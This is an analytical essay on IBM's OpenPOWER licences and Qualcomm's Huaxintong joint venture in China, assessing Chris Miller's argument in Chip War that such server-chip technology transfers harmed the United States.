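# Qualcomm's Huaxintong venture and IBM's OpenPOWER licences in China as warnings for AI

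## Why American firms shared server-chip designs with China

Between 2013 and 2016, three American chip firms, IBM, Qualcomm and AMD, agreed to share server-processor technology with partners in China. IBM opened its Power processor technology to Chinese licensees through its OpenPOWER programme. Qualcomm set up a joint venture, Huaxintong, with the province of Guizhou, and AMD, which was short of cash, licensed designs to a Chinese partner. Chris Miller's history of the semiconductor industry, *Chip War* (2022), discusses the three deals together in a chapter called "Technology Transfer" and presents them as good for the firms but not for the United States. American firms now face a similar choice over AI chips and models, so it matters whether Miller is right about the older deals.

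A server is a computer that does work for many other computers at once, usually from a data centre. It might hold a bank's accounts, deliver web pages or run a company's databases. Its main chip, the server processor, has to handle more memory and more simultaneous tasks than the processor in a phone or laptop, and run for years with almost no interruption. Few firms have ever made a competitive server processor.

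### What a chip deal can transfer

A deal to "share chip technology" can cover four different things: an instruction set, a finished processor design, the skill to design the next processor, and the ability to manufacture chips.

An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor understands, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Programmers build software for a particular instruction set, and it will not run on a chip that uses a different one unless someone rebuilds or translates it. An instruction set is therefore valuable mostly because of the programs that already exist for it. According to *Chip War*, x86, the set that Intel's processors use, came to dominate personal computers because IBM's first personal computer happened to use it, not because of technical merit. In Noahpinion's interview *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, Miller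 also attributes its dominance to how closely it worked with Microsoft's Windows. Intel and AMD guard the rights to x86, whereas the British firm Arm earns its money by licensing its own instruction set and designs to others.

A processor design is the detailed plan of a chip that carries out those commands. Two firms can use the same instruction set and produce chips of very different speed and cost, and most of the expense is in the design. Designing one leading-edge chip costs more than $100 million, according to the extracts from Miller's book in Energy Skeptic's *Book review of “Chip War” and the Fragility of microchips*. A design licence lets another firm use such a plan. Some licences also let the holder modify the design, and some expire.

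Owning a chip design does not give a firm the skill to create the next one. The best evidence for this in Miller's *Chip War* comes from the Soviet Union, whose spies were good at obtaining Western chips. The book explains that much of the know-how never left the company that had it, and often nobody had written it down. In 1985 the CIA studied Soviet microprocessors and found a steady supply of Intel and Motorola replicas, always about five years behind. The industry moved so fast that a copied design was old by the time a factory could produce it. A licence that comes with training, or a joint venture in which engineers from both sides work on the same chip, can pass on some of the know-how that the Soviet copyists missed.

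Since the late 1980s, many chip firms have designed chips without owning factories, paying contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. A firm with a good design and enough money could therefore have its chips made abroad, even if factories in its own country were not advanced enough to make them.

Around 2013 Chinese firms could license Arm's instruction set like anyone else, but not x86, for which most server software was written. They had engineers who could design phone chips. After the Japanese earthquake of March 2011, Huawei, the telecoms company, had asked its consultants to assess the risks in its supply chain, identified the 250 semiconductors that mattered most to its products and begun designing as many of them as it could. But no Chinese firm had a server processor that could compete with Intel's, or a team that had brought several generations of one to market.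 Manufacturing lagged further still. The market shares that Energy Skeptic reproduces from the book give China 5 percent of chip design, 2 percent of the ready-made circuit blocks from which many chips start, less than 1 percent of design software and 7 percent of fabrication, none of it at the leading edge. Those figures date from some years after the deals, so China's shares in 2013 were probably lower.

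For a Chinese official who wanted domestic server chips soon, it made sense to buy a finished design and as much of the expertise behind it as the seller would share. TSMC could manufacture the chips, and it took orders from Chinese customers such as Huawei until Washington began to restrict them in 2020.

### Intel's lead, Beijing's plan and Snowden's documents

Intel held the largest share of the market for data-centre chips when Qualcomm announced its venture (Fortune, 2016). According to Miller, Intel had few reasons to bargain with Beijing over server processors, while the American firms that had lost ground to it were looking for any advantage. *Chip War* observes that nearly every chip firm has technology in fields it does not lead and will gladly share it for a price. A processor line that was losing to Intel earned less each year in open competition, but it was still worth a great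 deal to a Chinese partner with nothing comparable.

According to Miller, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea had already built their chip industries partly by requiring foreign partners to transfer technology or train local workers, and by playing Silicon Valley firms off against one another. In China, foreign firms shared know-how in return for permission, or the hope of permission, to sell in a protected market. MacroPolo's *From Windfalls to Pitfalls* (2018), a history of Qualcomm in China, describes the usual arrangement as a joint venture in which the foreign firm held a minority stake and contributed at least its expertise.

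Qualcomm's bargaining position weakened between 1999 and 2014. In 1999 Wu Jichuan, the minister responsible for telecoms, demanded that Qualcomm lower its royalties, develop a phone that also ran on the rival European standard, and share its chipset design. Qualcomm refused, and could do so because Beijing wanted American support for joining the World Trade Organization and the Clinton administration had taken up the company's case. Qualcomm entered the market without giving up its design. By 2014 it was earning more in China than in the rest of the world combined, and China had long since joined the WTO.

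Beijing also made chips a higher priority in 2014. In June the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines that aimed to bring the main branches of the integrated-circuit industry to an advanced international level by 2030. A national investment fund followed within months. An advanced factory already cost well over $10 billion, and Miller thinks only a government would gamble that much. He puts total Chinese chip subsidies in the tens of billions of dollars but warns that nobody can count them well, because much of the money passes through local governments and state-owned banks. Provinces also competed for projects, and a former head of a Chinese chip manufacturer told Miller that every governor wanted a factory and used both subsidies and veiled threats to get one.

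Chinese leaders had both economic and security reasons for this. In most years of the 2000s and 2010s, the country spent more on imported chips than on imported oil. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents on American surveillance of foreign networks, and by Miller's account the capabilities they described surprised even China's specialists. American equipment in Chinese banks and telephone exchanges now looked like a possible means of spying. In 2014 the leadership sped up a campaign known as "De-IOE", which All About Industries' *After 25 years IBM closes two FE centers in China* describes as a demand that state-owned companies stop using IBM, Oracle and EMC products. The US-China Business Council's *IBM to Share its Technology with Chinese Firms* mentions a draft anti-terrorism law that would have put pressure on foreign technology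 companies, and a sharp fall in IBM's Chinese sales after the leaks.

Distrust of this kind made a design licence more attractive than a sale. A buyer cannot easily tell what a sealed foreign chip does, whereas a licensee that holds the design can at least inspect it, perhaps add its own encryption, and sell the result as a domestic product. IBM's chief executive, Virginia Rometty, made the offer openly at a government-sponsored forum in Beijing in March 2015. Rometty said that a country of 1.3 billion people would want its own IT industry, and that though some firms might find that frightening, IBM found it "a great opportunity" (Hennelly, 2015, *IBM to help Chinese build IT, instead of just selling to them*).

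The three firms were helping customers who intended eventually to do without them, and none could have mistaken the direction of Chinese policy. Miller said in the Noahpinion interview that Xi Jinping and other leaders had repeatedly stated the goal of self-reliance since at least 2014. He said the common argument from defenders of chip sales, that American export controls drove China towards self-reliance, therefore gets the chronology backward.

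### What Washington could review

The US government had two main instruments in the mid-2010s, and each could miss a deal of this type.

US export controls cover know-how as well as goods, so sending a processor design to China counts as an export. But a firm needed a licence from the Commerce Department only if the technology met the department's control thresholds for China, or if the recipient or intended use was itself restricted, as when the recipient was on the Entity List. Much commercial computing technology fell below the thresholds. Miller remarks that even the Chinese military had little difficulty buying advanced American chips off the shelf.

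The other instrument was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury secretary that screens foreign takeovers for risks to national security. Before 2018 it could review only transactions that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business. It therefore could not review a design licence, which gives nobody control of the licensor, or an American firm's contribution of technology to a new company in Guizhou, which is not an American business.

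Foreign takeovers of American technology firms, by contrast, were becoming very hard. TechCentral counted at least half a dozen that collapsed over CFIUS's concerns in little more than a year after Donald Trump took office. In March 2018 the government stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying Qualcomm, partly out of fear that Huawei would gain in wireless technology. In *U.S. Tech Not for Sale* (Treasury & Risk, 2018), Scott Kennedy, an analyst of Chinese economic policy, said that a semiconductor deal could now fail even if no Chinese entity was "anywhere near" it. Yet Qualcomm's own joint venture with a Chinese province was then in its third year. In August 2018 Congress widened CFIUS's powers to cover some minority investments. An early draft of the law would also have let CFIUS review technology that American firms contributed to ventures abroad, but Congress dropped this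 and left such transfers to a companion law on export controls.

### Miller's argument and its critics

Miller's chapter is narrative history, so the premises and conclusion below are a rough reconstruction of its argument.

Premise 1: Each firm had sound commercial reasons to share its technology.

Premise 2: The firm did not bear the cost that a stronger Chinese chip industry would impose on the United States.

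Premise 3: The rules of the time gave Washington no straightforward way to stop the deals.

Conclusion: American firms could be expected to hand over technology that the country would have done better to keep, and they did.

The commercial reasons are easy to document. Miller says that IBM's trade of technology for market access "made business sense". The company's chips had a second-rate reputation, it was unlikely to win back Chinese customers without Beijing's approval, and it was moving from hardware to services. China had enormous leverage over Qualcomm, and some industry analysts linked its venture there to a pricing dispute it had just settled with Beijing. AMD was close to bankruptcy.

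It is less clear how freely the firms acted. Miller also writes that Beijing was "strong-arming" American companies, and MacroPolo holds that no company would willingly hand over critical technology, because doing so creates future competitors. But Rometty's speech does not sound coerced. The difference matters for policy because a ban on transfers may help a coerced firm, which can then tell Beijing that the law forbids it to share, whereas a willing firm will look for a way around the ban.

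Miller's evidence that the rules failed comes mainly from AMD's deal in China. Intel reportedly warned the government that the deal harmed American interests and threatened Intel's own business. Officials found no simple way to block it and let it through, which angered people in Congress and the Pentagon. Intel was not a neutral source, but its complaint shows that a company other than AMD expected the deal to harm it.

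The weakest part of Miller's argument is the claim that sharing these designs harmed the United States. If the technology was second-rate, giving it away may have done the country little harm. He could reply that a second-rate American design was still far ahead of anything Chinese. That is true, but the harm then depends on whether the recipients learned to build on it. Miller says that most Chinese chip ventures lived on subsidies and rarely produced meaningful new technology, and that Huaxintong closed in 2019 with little of value to show. His claim of national harm therefore rests largely on expertise passing to other Chinese companies, and he says only that some of Huaxintong's "appears to have transferred".

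History offers support to both sides. Sorin Krammer, reviewing *Chip War* for a business-policy journal, contrasts the Soviet Union, which copied chips and stayed behind, with Japan, which licensed American technology and overtook American firms in several products. South Korea then rose with the help of joint ventures and licences from American firms, at a time when Washington wanted a counterweight to Japan. Licensing has created strong competitors before, in countries with capable firms of their own. But the economist Kenneth Flamm (2024), also reviewing *Chip War*, notes that individual chip firms have often tried to follow the leader cheaply and typically did badly, because costs fall with accumulated output and early entrants keep their advantage. Flamm's point applies most to manufacturing. It matters less for these deals because a firm that only designs chips can benefit from TSMC's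 experience by paying TSMC to make them.

Flamm also objects to Miller's treatment of export controls as a remedy. Miller thinks Western controls did less to hold back the Soviet chip industry than people suppose, yet he calls controls on China potentially devastating, and Flamm is "left wondering what changed". Part of an answer is in the book. By the 2010s a handful of firms, most of them American or in allied countries, controlled the tools and software that every advanced chipmaker needed. That explains why a government can cut off manufacturing, but it applies less well to designs, because a licensee keeps them once it has them.

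Other reviewers describe the book's perspective and emphasis more than they dispute its claims. In its review of *Chip War*, The Chip Letter describes the perspective as that of an American policymaker. That perspective tends to make a transfer to China look like a loss before anyone has measured it. The Asia Times reviewer is more sympathetic to the difficulty of telling commercial and national interests apart, which is often hard in a trading republic because commerce creates the wealth that pays for power. The military reviewer at NDU Press (2023) sees American dependence on Taiwan as the book's central claim, which makes the server deals a side story. Flamm finds the details of Chinese policy vague and complains that IBM appears only occasionally, mostly when it is handing its technology to someone else. The book explains why IBM was willing to license its processors but gives little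 detail about what the licences contained.

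## IBM's OpenPOWER licences and what Chinese firms made of them

IBM launched OpenPOWER in August 2013 to get other firms to build servers around its Power processors, which until then almost no other company had used. The first members were Google, the graphics-chip maker Nvidia, the networking firm Mellanox and the board maker Tyan, so the programme did not begin as a China policy. But IBM's sales in China started to drop in the same quarter, and in January 2014 a Chinese start-up became the first company to license IBM's newest processor design.

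### What a licensee could see, change and have made

A licensee could study the blueprints of the processor and its software, and could hire IBM or another company to make the chips, according to IBM's *New OpenPOWER consortium announced*. The consortium planned to release the firmware, the software that controls a chip's basic functions, as open source. Brad McCredie, the IBM vice president who led the effort, said in AIwire's *Chinese Startup To Make Its Own Power8 Server Chips* that the first Chinese licensee could change the design as it wished.

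The licence was generous on paper. It gave the licensee a finished processor design, the right to use its instruction set, and a free choice of factory. The licensee would still have to learn to design the next processor by working through changes to the design, preferably alongside IBM's engineers.

A company could also take part in OpenPOWER without a design licence. Tyan bought finished chips from IBM and designed only the boards and servers around them. A firm learns little about processors from such work.

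The price and duration of the design licences remain unclear. IBM had not disclosed the terms by March 2015, according to *IBM Technology Adopted in Chinese Chips, Servers* (2015). It is therefore hard to say whether a Chinese licensee could have used the design indefinitely, or whether it had any claim to the next generation.

In August 2019 IBM made the Power instruction set royalty-free. Any firm can now use it to build a Power-compatible processor, but has to design the processor itself. The earlier licences, by contrast, covered POWER8, a complete server processor with twelve cores, each able to run eight streams of instructions at once. IBM expected it to deliver about two and a half times the performance of its predecessor. A company that wanted to skip years of engineering would have gained far more from a POWER8 licence than from the free instruction set.

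### IBM's falling sales and Rometty's speech

*IBM forms a partnership with Chinese rival Inspur* (Taipei Times, 2014) reports that IBM's sales in China, adjusted for currency changes, fell 20 percent year on year in the first quarter of 2014 and 11 percent in the second, and that hardware made up almost half of its revenue there. In May 2014 Bloomberg reported that the Chinese government was studying whether the banks' reliance on IBM threatened national security. IBM said it knew of no policy against Chinese banks using its servers.

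Snowden's leaks explain only part of the decline. Power servers were losing customers to x86 everywhere, and in January 2014 IBM agreed to sell its x86 server business to the Chinese firm Lenovo. Licensing gave IBM a way to keep earning from Power as customers in China increasingly wanted Chinese suppliers, because a bank could buy a Chinese-branded server and still run IBM's database on it.

Prickett Morgan (2014), in *IBM Licenses Power8 Chips To Chinese Startup*, guessed at a further motive: IBM might be preparing to stop manufacturing servers altogether, and a licensee that took the design to other factories would help IBM find out how well its design tools worked there. He admitted that he might be seeing plans that did not exist.

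Chinese officials endorsed OpenPOWER in the autumn of 2014. Ken King, who managed IBM's OpenPOWER alliances, said the endorsement had raised demand and described the result as "a local China pull versus an IBM push". King had an obvious interest in saying so, but his remark fits the view that IBM was a willing partner better than it fits Miller's word "strong-arming".

In March 2015, IBM's chief executive, Rometty, gave a speech in Beijing offering to help China build its own IT industry, which turned these separate deals into a declared strategy. Miller and Shih (2015), in *IBM to share technology with China in strategy shift*, explained that the new approach let Chinese companies build everything from chips and servers based on IBM's architecture to the software that runs on them. The US-China Business Council called the speech a reversal of IBM's China policy. The Register's *IBM in China*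 said it only made explicit what IBM's recent strategy had already implied, and the dates support this, since the first Chinese licence was by then fourteen months old.

### Suzhou PowerCore and the CP1

Suzhou PowerCore, a start-up backed by Jiangsu Province, held that licence. The OpenPOWER Foundation's *Suzhou PowerCore Technology Co. Intends To Use IBM POWER Technology* (2014) announced on 19 January 2014 that PowerCore had joined the foundation, along with a Jiangsu research institute tasked with promoting Power software and hardware across China. PowerCore hoped to sell to banks, telecoms companies, retailers and transport firms, which had long been profitable markets for IBM.

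PowerCore planned to start with modest changes to POWER8 and have IBM produce the chips at its factory in East Fishkill, New York. Later it would make larger changes and could move production elsewhere, which Prickett Morgan expected to take years. He suspected the arrangement was "more of a teaching exercise than anything else". This matters for Miller's argument because a teaching exercise can fail as a business and still leave engineers who know how to modify a server processor.

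PowerCore presented its first chip, the CP1, in March 2015. Its chairman, Adam Zhu, said the company was talking to Chinese telecoms carriers and power companies and expected the chip to be ready in June. On 10 June the OpenPOWER Foundation's *OpenPOWER Accelerates Open Innovation with New Member Products and Free Development Cloud* (2015) announced that customers could order the chip. The first server to use it would be RedPower, from the Chinese company Zoom Netcom.

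Probably little of the CP1 was PowerCore's own work. The first orders came only seventeen months after the licence was announced, and McCredie had said that designing a chip and getting it into production generally takes two years or more. The foundation's announcement describes the CP1 as the first Power chip for the Chinese market but mentions no feature that PowerCore had added. IBM encouraged its licensees to add custom features that they controlled, partly to answer Chinese fears of foreign spying. A chip with few such features would have done little to calm those fears, since PowerCore would have been vouching for a processor that IBM's engineers had designed.

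The chip did make it into a working server. In April 2016 the foundation listed the RedPower machine as "OpenPOWER Ready", a label for products that have shown a minimum set of characteristics and should work with other members' equipment (OpenPOWER Foundation's *Zoom Server OpenPower8/CP1* (2016)). The listing does not show that anyone bought the server, and no sales figures for the CP1 appear to be public in English or Chinese. It is also unclear whether PowerCore ever reached the second stage of its plan.

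The CP1 would have been difficult to sell in any case. A Chinese bank that already ran IBM's Power servers could have moved its programs to the chip fairly easily, but most other customers had software for x86. An engineer at Rackspace, an American cloud company that was developing its own Power server, said recent versions of Linux had made switching much easier and that Power chips could run some work ten to twenty times faster. An Intel spokesman replied that sales of Intel's server chips had risen steadily while IBM's volumes fell. Both men had products to promote, but the Intel spokesman based his argument on actual sales.

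### Teamsun and Inspur

IBM's arrangement with Beijing Teamsun Technology covered more of the machine. Mozur (2015), in *IBM Venture With China Stirs Concerns*, reported that IBM had agreed to give Teamsun a partial blueprint of its higher-end servers and their software, and had obtained permission under US export law. The aim was to build a complete Chinese supply chain of computers and software on IBM's technology, so that China would eventually not need American products.

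Shen Changxiang, a 74-year-old former military engineer, joined the project in December 2014 as its chief scientist on behalf of the Chinese government. Shen had supervised the cybersecurity of China's strategic missile arsenal, led computer-security research for the navy, and warned against relying on American technology. His job was to help Teamsun absorb and build on the technology IBM had licensed. The appointment of such a senior scientist shows that Beijing was serious about learning from the technology and wanted more than a supply of servers.

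Teamsun's case also complicates Miller's point that the rules gave Washington no straightforward way to stop such deals. IBM needed, or at least sought, permission, and American officials granted it when they could have objected. They may have judged the technology harmless, or they may have focused on the technology and paid too little attention to the people who would be studying it.

The 2015 reporting dates from an early stage of Teamsun's project, so it does not show whether the company learned to design a high-end server without IBM. Among IBM's Chinese partners, Teamsun had the clearest plan to replace IBM, and the project's outcome would be the best test of whether the licences did the harm critics feared.

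Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, had less to learn from IBM about processors. When the two companies became partners in August 2014, Inspur was running a campaign called "IBM to Inspur" to win over IBM's customers. Inspur agreed to offer IBM's database and its WebSphere software, which connects business applications, on its own servers, and to design new systems around POWER8 chips. IBM kept its software in organisations where its hardware was no longer welcome, and Inspur could reassure customers who did not want to give up IBM's programs.

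The partnership led to real hardware. AnandTech's *OpenPOWER Gains Support as Inventec, Inspur, Supermicro Develop POWER8-Based Servers* describes a two-processor Inspur machine with room for up to two terabytes of memory, along with POWER8 servers from Zoom and from another Chinese firm, Neu Cloud Oriental. Inspur's machine used IBM's processor, so the company still depended on IBM for the hardest part to replace. But Inspur had other American partners. It supplied Intel chips to Chinese supercomputer centres, and in September 2015 the networking company Cisco announced a joint venture with it, so cutting off IBM's help would probably have slowed Inspur very little.

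### The security objections of 2015

In October 2015 Defense Group Inc., a security firm that did classified analysis for the US government, published *Open Power, Hidden Dangers*, a report that accused IBM of "endangering the national and economic security of the United States" and claimed that the partnerships were already doing damage. The New York Times' *U.S. Tech Giants May Blur National Security Boundaries in China Deals* (2015) set out the evidence, which came from public sources. Besides Shen's role at Teamsun, the report noted that Inspur sold the Chinese military a rugged hand-held computer and messaging software, and that another partner, CCore, provided specialised chips for weapons control.

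Defense Group, which had a reputation for being tough on China, would not say who had paid for the report, but others shared its objection. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, welcomed the report as a useful check. He accepted that American firms should be free to sell what was generally available on the world market, but wanted the government to stop sales of advanced technology with military uses. James McGregor, a consultant on China, described the problem much as Miller later would. He said Chinese companies had to do their best for their government while American companies answered only to shareholders, "so who is looking out for the United States?"

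IBM rejected the report. A spokesman, Edward Barbini, said that OpenPOWER was not specific to China and that its technology was "commercially available, general purpose" and needed no US export licence. The April article in The New York Times (2015) had also said that IBM was doing nothing in China that it did not do elsewhere, and had found no sign that the partnerships had broken American law.

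Barbini's statement seems to conflict with the earlier report that IBM had received export permission for Teamsun, but both may be true. Blueprints of high-end servers could have required approval even if the standard OpenPOWER material did not, and by October the newspaper was reporting that the government had vetted and approved many elements of the programme.

The claim that IBM treated every country alike is a weaker defence than it sounds, because it only answers the charge of favouring China, which was not the main one. The same blueprint carries different risks at Google than at a company whose chief scientist used to protect missile systems. Equal treatment also suited Beijing well. The Obama administration was then trying to persuade China to drop rules that made foreign firms hand over technology in return for market access, and IBM was offering the technology anyway.

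However, Defense Group established only who the partners were and whom they sold to, not that IBM's technology had improved any weapon. The CP1 had been on sale for only four months. CCore's work on weapons control shows that it had military customers, but they may have had no use for a large server processor. The report gave good reasons to watch the partnerships closely, but too little evidence for its claim that damage had already been done.

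Some analysts doubted that civilian and military work could be cleanly separated. Tai Ming Cheung, who studies China's defence industry, said Beijing's efforts to integrate the two made them increasingly hard to tell apart. Scott Kennedy thought the size of the Chinese market made it very difficult to keep commercial technology out. Their remarks suggest that a rule aimed only at military buyers would have missed much of what worried Defense Group.

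### Later Power chips in China

Another company, Hexin Technology, made the most serious known Chinese attempt to design a server processor for the Power instruction set. 3DTested's *New Chinese chip uses IBM's open standard Power ISA instead of x86*, which appears to date from 2023, reports that Hexin had switched on the second test version of its HX-C2000 processor. The first version had run in 2022, and Hexin planned mass production for the following year. The company had about 400 staff, many recruited from an IBM research centre, and said they had "reconstructed" IBM's closed design methods, including the software tools and the order of work.

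If that account is right, Hexin had acquired some of the know-how that a blueprint leaves out, much of it through hiring. Export controls on designs would not have stopped engineers from changing employers. Licences may also have helped, since *合芯科技*, a profile of Hexin on the site of the Chinese database project openGauss, describes the company as working closely with leading international technology licensors. It is unclear whether Hexin inherited anything from PowerCore.

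Whatever Hexin learned did not keep it in business. Liang and Li reported in *China's domestic CPU maker Hexin collapses* in November 2024 that the company had failed amid a wave of closures and layoffs at Chinese chip start-ups. Hexin had little time to sell the HX-C2000, if it finished the chip at all. Like PowerCore, it also had a processor that few server programs used well. Its engineers may have taken their skills to other Chinese chip firms, in which case China gained more than the collapse suggests.

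A more modest use of IBM's technology lasted longer. In 2010, PowerCore's sister company, C*Core, licensed the instruction set of PowerPC, a relative of Power that is common in small embedded devices. C*Core designed its own chips and had shipped more than 70 million by the end of 2012, for products such as digital televisions and cars, though some of its designs used another American instruction set. A company disclosure in China Securities Journal (2025) shows that its existing line of car controllers was still based on PowerPC. Its newest controller uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that no single company owns, and keeps the basic software compatible with the older chips. Zheng Jiang, who ran both sister companies in 2014, was still C*Core's chairman in April 2026, according to China Securities Journal (2026).

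C*Core's licence predates OpenPOWER, so its success is weak evidence about the programme. But it does suggest that a Chinese firm got lasting value from IBM when it took only the instruction set and designed its own chips, which were simple enough for its engineers to master. PowerCore started with a far better processor but had much less experience of its own to build on.

There is also little evidence that IBM benefited. Its Chinese sales fell by only 1 percent in the last quarter of 2014, which Miller and Shih describe as stabilisation. But the comparison was with late 2013, when sales had already dropped sharply, so IBM had stopped losing ground without recovering what it had lost. Soon after Rometty's speech, the US-China Business Council wrote that sales had begun to increase, but it gave no figures, and it was far too early for new partnerships to have had much effect. *IBM Revives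 Its Fight With Intel Over Server Chip Dominance* (Darrow, 2016) reported that in August 2016 an analyst at the research firm IDC still listed Chinese demand among three things that would decide whether Power succeeded. All About Industries later reported that IBM was closing two research and development centres in China after 25 years. The closures may have had other causes, but they do not fit the "great opportunity" Rometty had described.

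## Qualcomm's Huaxintong venture, 2016 to 2019

IBM licensed its processors to Chinese companies that it did not own or run. Qualcomm went further and, in January 2016, became part-owner of a new server-chip company, Huaxintong, with Guizhou, a poor province in south-western China. In November 2018, Huaxintong announced that its only processor was in production. It closed about five months later.

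### Qualcomm's dispute with Beijing

Qualcomm designs the chips that connect phones to mobile networks, and it owns patents that phone makers can hardly avoid using. The Wire China puts its patent fees at around 4 percent of a handset's sale price. A trade group of Chinese phone makers called such fees exorbitant, and in November 2013 investigators raided Qualcomm's offices in Beijing and Shanghai at dawn. A week later the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it was investigating whether the company had abused its market power. According to an August 2017 New York Times article, reposted by Top Tech Site as *How This U.S. Tech Giant Is Backing China’s Tech Ambitions*, some executives asked the Obama administration to raise the matter with China's leaders. The Clinton administration had pressed China on the company's behalf in the 1990s, but this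 time Beijing did not back down.

Qualcomm settled in February 2015, paying a fine of $975 million, about 8 percent of its annual revenue in China, and agreeing to lower its prices there. It also promised to move more of its high-end manufacturing to Chinese partners and to improve the country's technology. Within about a year it had set up a $150 million fund for Chinese start-ups and agreed to work with SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker, on producing smartphone chips.

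After the settlement, Qualcomm still needed Chinese phone makers to sign licences on the new terms. Higginbotham (2016), in *Qualcomm Forms Joint Venture In China to Take on Intel*, reported that the company had spent 2015 fighting to get those signatures. She asked Anand Chandrasekher, who ran Qualcomm's data-centre group, whether the Guizhou venture might help its other business in China. Chandrasekher did not know, but said that "if there is a halo effect then fantastic, we'll take it".

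Qualcomm also had commercial reasons. In 2015 it had made data centres one of its five strategic priorities, though Intel held 96 percent of the market. Qualcomm's server chips would use Arm's instruction set, so customers would have to rebuild software written for Intel's x86. Chinese cloud companies looked like easier customers than American ones because they did not yet run huge data centres full of Intel equipment. Baidu, the search company, already used some Arm chips for storage.

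These reasons explain why Qualcomm wanted Chinese server customers, but not why it partnered with a provincial government. The settlement is a more likely explanation for the partnership. The Information reported that Qualcomm had promised to invest in the Chinese economy as part of the settlement, though no published term appears to have required a server-chip venture.

### The terms of January 2016

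Huaxintong had registered capital of RMB 1.85 billion, about $280 million. According to Qualcomm's announcement, Guizhou's investment arm took 55 percent and a Qualcomm subsidiary 45 percent. Qualcomm would license its server-chip technology to the venture and provide "R&D processes", its methods for developing a chip. Derek Aberle, Qualcomm's president, also promised help in applying them. The Soviet copyists had lacked this kind of know-how, which Huaxintong was to get from Qualcomm's engineers.

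According to Higginbotham, the partners planned three stages. Huaxintong would first sell Qualcomm's own server chips, then use the licensed design to make a slightly modified version for Chinese cloud companies, and finally have its engineers work with Qualcomm's on a completely new chip. Only the new chip would have required Huaxintong's staff to learn how to design a server processor.

The venture was part of Guizhou's attempt to get rich through data centres. The province offered cheap electricity and cool weather. In its announcement, Qualcomm mentioned a planned cluster of more than 2.5 million servers for companies including China's three big state telecoms carriers. Chen Min'er, the province's Communist Party secretary and a confidant of Xi Jinping, attended the signing.

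Yicai Global reversed the ownership shares, giving Qualcomm 55 percent. Qualcomm's announcement, the better source, put its share at 45 percent, as did *Huaxintong to build US research center* (Ma, Zhang and Yang, 2017). Yicai's article also said that Chinese funds made up most of the capital, which contradicts its 55 percent figure.

In the same article, Yicai considered Qualcomm to be in charge whatever the shares were, because Qualcomm licensed its technology to Huaxintong and kept the ownership. The Times had written in 2017 that the Chinese government would control the chips and take most of the profits. Both can be true, because Guizhou could outvote Qualcomm on how to run the company, but the company's product depended on a design Qualcomm owned.

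Qualcomm said the American government had approved the deal, so Washington apparently had the same chance to object that it had with IBM's blueprints for Teamsun. It is not clear which agency approved the deal or how closely it looked at what Huaxintong's engineers would learn.

### From Centriq to StarDragon

Huaxintong needed rights from two companies, because Qualcomm owned the processor design and Arm owned the instruction set. In July 2016, Arm announced that the venture had taken a multiyear licence to ARMv8-A, the version of the instruction set that Qualcomm's server chips used (Arm, 2016). In principle, this licence would have let Huaxintong keep designing Arm chips without Qualcomm.

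In practice, Huaxintong had a great deal to learn first. "We are scrambling to absorb all the licensed technologies from Qualcomm," its chief executive, Wang Kai, told Ma and colleagues in May 2017. By then the partners had put in another RMB 1 billion, and Huaxintong had a chip-design centre in Beijing, a packaging site in Guiyang, the provincial capital, and an office in Shanghai. Ma and colleagues say the Shanghai office was for chip production, but TechNode calls it a research and development centre. TechNode is probably right, since Qualcomm had no factories and used Samsung to manufacture its server chip.

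That chip, the Centriq 2400, went on sale in November 2017. It had up to 48 cores of Qualcomm's own design. Microsoft was among the potential customers at the launch. But AMD had introduced its EPYC server processors five months earlier, and Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm Leaves Centriq 2400 Server Chip to the Chinese* reported that their good value made Centriq look less attractive. EPYC chips also ran x86 software, so a customer who wanted a cheaper alternative to Intel no longer had to move to Arm.

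A year later, Huaxintong announced that its own processor, the StarDragon 4800, was in mass production. Yicai called it the first commercial Arm server processor made in China, which gives the venture too much credit. Tom's Hardware, which calls the chip the Thang Long 4800, said it seemed almost identical to the Centriq 2400 except for its encryption module. CNX Software's *Qualcomm Centriq ArmServer SoCs Are Truly Dead with the Closure of HuaXinTong* describes it as "allegedly a customized version" of the 48-core Centriq 2460.

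The timing also suggests that nearly all of StarDragon was Qualcomm's work. The production announcement came only eighteen months after Wang's remark about absorbing the technology, and IBM's McCredie had said that a new chip usually takes at least two years. Eighteen months was enough time to modify a finished design, but probably not to create one.

The encryption module was Huaxintong's main known contribution. It used algorithms that met China's standard for commercial encryption, which would have mattered to state customers who distrusted American equipment after Snowden's leaks. Engineers can usually add such a module alongside a processor's cores without redesigning them, so it shows little about whether the team could have designed a server processor alone. Tom's Hardware inferred that the module probably let the Chinese government decrypt traffic at will. The only evidence it offered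 was Huaxintong's statement that the module met the standard, and using a national encryption standard does not in itself create a back door.

### Why the venture closed

By the time StarDragon went into production, Qualcomm had largely abandoned the data-centre business it came from. According to CNX Software, Qualcomm decided to give up Centriq in the middle of 2018. That December it laid off 269 people in the United States, most of them in its data-centre unit, which shrank from nearly 1,000 employees to about 50 within a year. TechNode reports these figures in an article about Huaxintong, so a reader could easily mistake them for the venture's, but they are Qualcomm's. Huaxintong still employed more than 400 people in April 2019, according to Yicai.

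Qualcomm said it would continue to support the venture. But in early April 2019 The Information reported that demand for Huaxintong's chips had never materialised and that some employees had stopped work on future projects. On 18 April executives told staff that the company would close by the end of the month. Singh (2019), in *Qualcomm's joint venture with Chinese province to shut down*, repeated The Information's report that the partners had invested $570 million by August 2018. If they contributed in proportion to their shares, Guizhou put in a little over $300 million.

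Most accounts of the closure depend on that one outlet. Li, in *Qualcomm said to end chip partnership with local government*, noted that the outlet had relied on ten unnamed employees and had given no reasons for the decision. Yicai and TechNode published some separate confirmation. Yicai reported that Wang had left the company and, when asked about the closure, said "It's a long story". Stewart Randall, a chip consultant in Shanghai, told TechNode that a meeting arranged with Huaxintong for May had fallen through.

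A manager at Arm told Yicai that the plan was bound to fail once Qualcomm said it would stop developing server chips. Arm had an interest in blaming Qualcomm rather than the market for Arm servers, but the argument is sound. A cloud company that rebuilds its software for a new instruction set expects to use it for several generations of chips. After Qualcomm withdrew, Huaxintong had a 2017 design with no obvious successor.

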